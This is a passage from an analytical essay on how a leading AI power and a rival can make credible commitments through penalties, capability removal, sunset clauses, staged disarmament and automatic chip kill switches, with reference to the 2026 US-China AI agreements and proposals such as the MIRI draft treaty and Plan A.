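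In a random sample of 234 agreements, Koremenos found that states favour limited terms when the future is hard to predict. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Koremenos, adds that states also favour them when they are more averse to risk. AI seems to meet both conditions. But Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) shows that renegotiation is less useful when states can't easily tell how well an agreement is working. If both sides keep their most important AI research secret, they may learn little from five years of experience.

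### Why an exit may frighten the rival

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, countries are equals that will keep dealing with each other, so each tolerates the other's temporary escapes from the agreement because it may need to escape itself. A rival that fears domination has less reason to tolerate them, because one temporary escape might be all the leader needs, and a penalty that restrains the leader today may be trivial once it is far ahead. A commitment with an exit that the leader controls therefore protects the rival less as the leader grows stronger.

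The rival also can't learn much from the leader's demand for an exit. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. An aggressive leader would want an easy exit so that it could attack later, but a peaceful leader would also want one in case the commitment proved to be a mistake.

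Arms control treaties rarely let a party suspend its obligations temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the agreements limiting long-range nuclear weapons had no such clause, though some allowed withdrawal after notice or expired on a set date. They suggest this is because governments face less unexpected political pressure at home over arms control than over trade. Governments would probably face more of it under an AI agreement, because companies would lose revenue and lobby for relief. But an AI agreement would also carry the military risks of an arms treaty, so a rival government might not accept an escape clause that the companies found useful.

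An exit from the agreement is less alarming if the leader has removed a capability that is slow to rebuild, because a rival that sees the leader rebuilding still has time to respond.

### Three possible remedies

A commitment could have a sunset date, on which it would expire unless both sides renewed it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main case in Koremenos (2001), began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A sunset date can give states time to learn whether a permanent commitment is wise.

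If a commitment has a sunset date, a hostile leader can wait for it to expire. Patell and Guest make the same point about money held by a third party. A sunset date is safer for the rival if it expects to have caught up by then. If the rival doesn't expect to catch up in time and thinks the leader will refuse to renew, it has a reason to attack shortly before the commitment expires.

The commitment could instead end when a specified condition is met. Bostrom observes that when a front-runner slows down on its own, its pause ends naturally once a competitor catches up. Including this condition in an agreement would protect the leader against a third state, but somebody would have to judge when that state had caught up, and the leader would have a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress.

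If the leader can leave the agreement only with the rival's consent, the rival keeps nearly all of its protection. The rival might well consent if a third state threatened them both, or if a ban was blocking safety research that both wanted. It wouldn't consent if it was cheating, so the agreement would also need an independent body that could release the leader after finding a breach.

The rival could also sell its consent. If the leader would lose 40 by being stuck, the rival could demand almost that much to release it. Suppose they settle on a payment of 20, so the leader loses 20 instead of 40. Suppose an exit the leader controls would reduce its loss to 10 but reassure the rival only half as much, reducing the gain from 10 to 5. The table shows what each commitment would then be worth to the leader.

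| Chance of error | No exit | Exit whenever the leader likes | Exit with the rival's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 20% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 30% | −2 | 2 | 4 |

With these numbers, an exit that needs consent is the best of the three, but its advantage depends on the rival agreeing. If the rival refused half the time, the leader's average loss from an error would rise to 30, and at a 30% chance of error the commitment would be worth only 1. An exit at the leader's discretion would then be better.

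**Small reciprocal steps.** The leader could give up its compute in ten stages, each adding 4 to the loss from being stuck. If it discovered a mistake after three stages, it would lose 12 instead of 40. Monitoring would let each side stop when the other did, and Koremenos notes that such tit-for-tat can keep states complying with an agreement that has no formal punishments. Deng and Conitzer modelled a similar gradual disarmament, in which neither player can gain much by exploiting the other's latest step.

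But giving up capability in small steps may not reassure a frightened rival soon enough. A leader with ten times its rival's compute would still have seven times as much after giving up 30%. Ten six-month stages would take five years, which is too long if the rival expects the leader to become dominant in two. Small steps therefore suit a slow shift in power better than a fast one.

### Should AI development itself slow down?

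Carlsmith thinks that governments and companies should at least develop the ability to slow AI down, which he calls building the brakes. He doesn't think competition makes this hopeless. Suppose there is a 50% chance of human extinction if one country rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its competitor builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush may do best to rush too. But if it expects the competitor to hold back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so it may prefer to hold back. If both countries believed these numbers and trusted each other to act on them, neither would need the threat of punishment to keep it from rushing.

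Bostrom stresses what delay costs the people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. If it raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would lengthen people's lives on average even with a 96% risk of killing everyone. Waiting can still be worthwhile if the risk is falling. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

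(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom uses 2.5% for m₀ and about 0.07% for m₁. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, the best time to launch is after about seven years, when it has reached 10%.

Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high and uses 0.75%, roughly the share of the world's population that dies each year. In the same formula, that raises the best delay to about 13 years. His figure seems better for a short delay, because Bostrom's includes the higher death rates that today's young people will face only when they are old. Carlsmith's larger objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI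 and calls that position abhorrent.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, since researchers could learn most from the finished system. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This order would alarm a rival that feared the leader, because the leader would pause only after it had the capability.

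Carlsmith expects that limits on compute could hold for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause of several decades is feasible, because algorithms are hard to police. He would prefer standards that apply at each new level of capability, with a procedure for approving the next level. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a longer delay, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They too want to be able to change course, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe "keeping the whole thing reversible" as part of the group's plan.

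## How can the two kinds be combined, and in what order?

A leading state can accept penalties almost at once, but giving up capability takes months or years of negotiation, counting and inspection. It could start with penalties and use the time they provide to arrange the removal of capability. In late 2026 the United States and China made several promises about AI, but none requires either country to give up a capability.

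### The agreements of 2026

At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

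Such a channel might keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. If a Chinese data centre suddenly lost power, for example, Beijing could ask whether the Americans were responsible. But the channel addresses only missing information, the first of Fearon's two causes of war, and not the commitment problem. It is also easy to abandon. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, earlier AI talks, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

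The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This agreement is broader than the promise Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new agreement will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

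The promise should make it less likely that a machine starts a war by itself. A rival that fears domination worries instead that a president will decide to disarm it with weapons that AI helped to design. That would be a human decision, so the agreement would allow it. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an officer had made a decision or just approved the software's recommendation.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. This removes capability, but from a rival that has not consented. If it works, it will widen the American lead that worries China.

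The third agreement is between the American government and six American companies. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation official.

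The accord contains no promise to China. It calls for companies to stop their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways, which wouldn't cover a government that ordered a model to attack a rival, because that use would be intended. The accord's main value to a later treaty may be the experience it gives auditors, who could eventually apply what they learn from checking one company's models to help check another country's.

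Some companies went further on their own. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's work, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A slowdown forgoes capability temporarily, but the companies keep their chips, staff and models and can speed up again at any time, so a rival government gains little security from it.

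### Two fuller proposals

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Developers would need permission to use more than 10²² operations. The coalition would find the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and gather them in monitored sites. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips. Penalties would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if necessary.

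The limits fit together fairly well. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, the 16 chips that anyone could keep outside monitored sites would reach the lower limit in 18 days but take about five years to reach the upper one.

The chips in the monitored sites would still work, however. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in about seven hours, and in a month it could train a model with 100 times the computation the limit allows. The draft mainly removes a state's ability to train large models in secret. If a state is willing to cheat openly, only the penalties and the lost years of research hold it back. The agreement would remove more capability if the sites were in countries that the chips' owners did not control.

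The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, and its *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that each country would regulate its own companies and let the other countries check that it was doing so. The monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first, and perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

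The same summary describes how the deal could end safely. If it broke down, each side would destroy the compute that the other had built since signing. It could use kill switches that it already controlled, or the two could put their new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each would then be next door to the rival, which could destroy it without bombing the owner's territory. (Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to this.)

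Plan A therefore postpones removal until the deal fails, and removal then has to be nearly complete. Suppose compute has grown 100-fold and one side keeps 5% of its new chips. It would have about six times as much compute as when it signed. By the square-root rule used earlier, it could do research about 2.4 times as fast as a rival that had started with the same compute and lost all its new chips. Plan A also leaves older chips alone, so a state that was far ahead at the start would still be far ahead after the deal collapsed.

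| Measure | Kind of commitment | Does it remove capability? | How a state could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks and incident channel | Hardly a commitment | No | Stop answering |
| Statement on human control of military AI | Incentive-changing, with no stated penalty | No | Let software decide, probably unseen |
| White House accord | Incentive-changing, for American companies only | No | Companies ignore their auditors |
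| Scher and colleagues' draft | Mostly incentive-changing, with fast detection | Secret training, and some research | Expel the inspectors |
| Plan A | Both | Only if the deal fails | Save new chips from destruction |

### Why power has to be given up before it shifts

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over Power*, asked why a rising state would let itself be attacked when it could limit its own future strength instead. In Chadefaux's model, a shift in power never causes war if both states know the facts and can bargain over the sources of their power. If war breaks out anyway, something must have made that bargaining impossible or not worthwhile. Third parties and domestic politics are two possible obstacles, and both apply to AI, because a leading country that gives up chips becomes weaker against other countries as well as its rival, and its companies lose money.

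The rival also has to secure any disarmament while its threat to fight is still effective. In the two-year example, the declining state's threat no longer works by next year, so a promise to disarm then would be no more enforceable than a promise to share the prize.

The leader has good reason to hesitate, because giving up capability would weaken its position in every later dispute, including those that have nothing to do with AI. In a 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon studied disputes over things, such as territory, that make their owner stronger. A state that gives up some of them has less power to resist the next demand. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, the leader would win a war 80% of the time, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. The rival could expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so the leader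 can keep 0.9. If the leader then gives up enough chips to cut its chance of winning to 60%, the rival could expect 0.3 from a war, and the leader can keep only 0.7 each year.

Chadefaux and Fearon describe two effects of the same concession. Giving up power can prevent a war today, but it can also leave a state with less of everything it bargains over later. A leading state can limit the second effect by settling the whole schedule of cuts, including the last, before making the first. Otherwise its rival can ask for another small cut each year, and none may seem worth a fight.

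Matching cuts in compute would help too. If both states halve their compute, the leader needs twice as long to develop a weapon that takes a fixed amount of computing, but the ratio of their compute stays the same. This would reassure a rival that fears a particular breakthrough, but would do less for one that simply fears being much weaker.

### A sequence

Suppose the leader would gain 2 by breaking its promise today, and AI progress adds 2 to that gain every year. Other countries can impose a penalty of 8 today, but that falls by 1 each year. The penalty is large enough to deter the leader until the end of the second year, when both figures reach 6. If removing the capability takes 18 months, the states have to start within six months.

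The two kinds of commitment also strengthen each other. If removing capability keeps the leader's possible gain at 2, the shrinking penalty will remain sufficient for six years instead of two. If removal only halves the growth of the gain, the penalty will remain sufficient for three years. So partial removal can be worthwhile, and penalties that would be useless on their own can be useful after it.

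One possible order is:

1. Each government makes whatever changes it can make alone, and the two define the incidents that they will report to each other.
2. They register their large data centres and chips, with trade penalties for hiding any.
3. They stop the dangerous capability from growing, for instance by freezing the number of chips or by building new data centres only where the other side can disable them.
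4. They reduce what they already have, with a date and a penalty for each step.
5. They keep inspecting after the last step.

Registration comes before removal because nobody can tell how much a state has given up without knowing what it had. Steps 2 and 3 are also less alarming to a leader than step 4, since they don't reduce its power. But the leader can't leave all its cuts until the end, as the Baruch Plan would have allowed.

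Several of Patell and Guest's ideas would fit into the first step. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects through Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can limit reporting on some of these programs to a few congressional committee leaders and staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending those limits for weapons that AI helped to create, and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. The Pentagon could also adopt a general policy against first strikes. All of these measures are easy to reverse, and new rules for AI-derived weapons risk convincing a rival that the weapons are nearly ready.

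Regular meetings between the two governments can also help, even though Patell and Guest regard private assurances as cheap talk, which proves little because a government can offer it whether or not it is sincere. Diplomats can use the meetings to negotiate stronger measures and to find out whether the other side believes the existing ones. Otherwise, the leader may learn that its promises have failed only when an attack begins.

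This sequence is most likely to fail through delay. A leader that expects to be stronger next year gains by dragging out the talks while the penalties keep things calm. The penalties therefore have to apply to missed deadlines as well as to an attack, because waiting for an attack would be too late. Some delays will be honest, and an escape clause could allow for them, but a leader that was stalling would use the clause too. Gan's test of how long a pause can last could help the two sides set the deadlines, though its results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows well.

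The technology might also arrive too late. If chips with reliable built-in locks are several years away and the penalties will hold for only two, the states will have to use cruder methods. They can already count chips, limit deliveries and choose where to build data centres.

### A penalty that nobody has to impose

Penalties lose their force partly because other countries have to impose them on a state that has become too strong to punish. Automatic degradation would remove the need for other countries to act. In Patell and Guest's simplest example, a switch cuts the power to a country's most important military data centres, permanently or for a fixed period, if sensors detect that the country has launched a first strike. Patell and Guest suggest in passing that America's rivals may already have a manual version, since a hacking campaign called Volt Typhoon has got into American infrastructure.

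Their precedent is the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, any participant could report that Iran was seriously failing to comply. Sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but it could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

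The procedure worked in September 2025, but it depended heavily on governments. In 2020 the United States tried to use it two years after leaving the deal. Almost every other member of the Council replied that the United States was no longer a participant, and the sanctions did not return. Britain, France and Germany succeeded five years later, only weeks before the power was due to expire in October, but Russia and China rejected the result. Sanctions can return automatically in law and still depend on each country to enforce them, whereas a data centre without electricity stops working even if governments reject the decision to cut it off.

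That speed is dangerous if the alarm is false. Suppose the leader has a 1% chance each year of breaking its promise, and the sensors catch 95% of breaches but also have a 2% chance each year of raising a false alarm. About two-thirds of all alarms will be false, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 18%. If the switch requires alarms from two independent sets of sensors, the chance of catching a breach falls to 90%, but about 96% of these joint alarms will be real.

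Sensors don't fail independently if someone is trying to fool them. An enemy facing an active shield benefits from hiding an attack, but automatic degradation gives it a reason to fake one, because the leader's own safeguards will then disable the leader's forces. A bigger penalty makes faking more attractive. The leader would want to hide a real attack, and might only have to jam a signal to do so. The designers could treat a lost signal as a breach, but a damaged cable might then shut down a country's defences.

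One remedy is to let people stop the process, as the Security Council could have done by voting. Patell and Guest are unsure whether this would be wise. A false alarm could be disastrous if nobody could stop the punishment, but a dominant state might bully anyone who had that power. A short lock, extended only if inspectors confirm the breach, would make a false alarm less harmful, but it would hardly restrain a leader that needed only a few days to win.

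It seems better for the switch to respond to an event earlier than a first strike. If the switch locked a data centre when the owner expelled inspectors, for example, the evidence would be much clearer and a mistake would do less damage. The leader would also lose the chips before it had used them to build a weapon. Its forces would still work, so a rival would have less to gain by faking a breach.

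The leader could still build new systems that have no switch. Patell and Guest suggest that any attempt to build such systems might also trigger the switch, but inspectors would first have to find them. The leader also has to accept the switch while others can still penalize it for refusing, and must be unable to disconnect the switch later. Automatic degradation may therefore keep a penalty in force through a shift in power, but states would still face the problem of timing.

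### Should a leading state bind itself at all?

Critics may see self-binding as a needless concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the leader benefits from avoiding a war, but this argument is strong only if war is reasonably likely. Suppose an attack would do the leader 100 units of harm. If the chance of an attack is 1%, even a commitment that removed the danger entirely would prevent only 1 unit of expected harm, so the leader should not give up half of its chips for it. Burdette and Demelash think the probability is low, so the critics are probably right that drastic measures would be a needless concession today.

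Their argument is weaker when it comes to preparation. A state gives up little, compared with disarmament, by setting up a registry of chips, agreeing on a list of reportable incidents and funding research on verification. If the danger grows, a state that has done this work will be able to offer to remove capability quickly. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it may be too late to reassure its rivals.

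A second worry is that a state which can bind itself will face more demands. Once a government has a reliable way to make promises, it can no longer turn down a demand by saying "I can't promise that," which is a useful reply in a negotiation. Chips held in another country could secure a pledge not to attack China, but they could just as well secure a concession on trade or Taiwan. Patell and Guest recommend looking for methods that suit only reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory is one such method, because the rival can't use it to enforce anything else. But the most flexible penalties, such as deposits of money or compute, are also the easiest to use for other purposes.

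The biggest obstacle seems to be a lack of domestic support. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. In September Trump again told reporters that whoever wins in AI wins. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have praised AI as a means of competing, which makes drastic joint action very difficult. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress have already criticised Plan A, which the blogger Scott Alexander introduces as a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

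Opinion could change, especially after a serious accident. Scher and colleagues point out that tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But people who fear losing control of AI want to stop its development everywhere, whereas a government that wants to reassure a rival might be content to keep its AI and limit how it can be used. The two could agree on monitoring chips and still disagree about its purpose.

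Other strategists would avoid the problem by preventing any state from getting far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues would preserve a balance through mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any bid for dominance. Aarne and Petrie would use locked chips to stop the leader from pulling away. Patell and Guest treat this as an alternative to restraint, since a state that never gains a decisive advantage need not promise not to use it. They admit that the difference is partly a matter of definition. A state whose chips stop it from turning powerful AI into weapons could be said either to lack the advantage or to be holding back from using it.

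Preserving a balance of power counts here as a thorough form of capability removal, because it aims to stop power from shifting at all. Its great advantage is that the rival can always enforce the deal on its own.

Parity requires the leader to give up more, however, because it loses its lead over its rival in ordinary competition as well as in war. Parity also needs constant adjustment, since a new training method could upset the balance within months. It would probably need more monitoring too, as Gan found for a pause between equals. A state unwilling to accept these terms could begin with restraint and keep parity as a fallback, but only while its rival is close enough for parity to be possible. American chip restrictions are currently widening the capability gap between the two countries.
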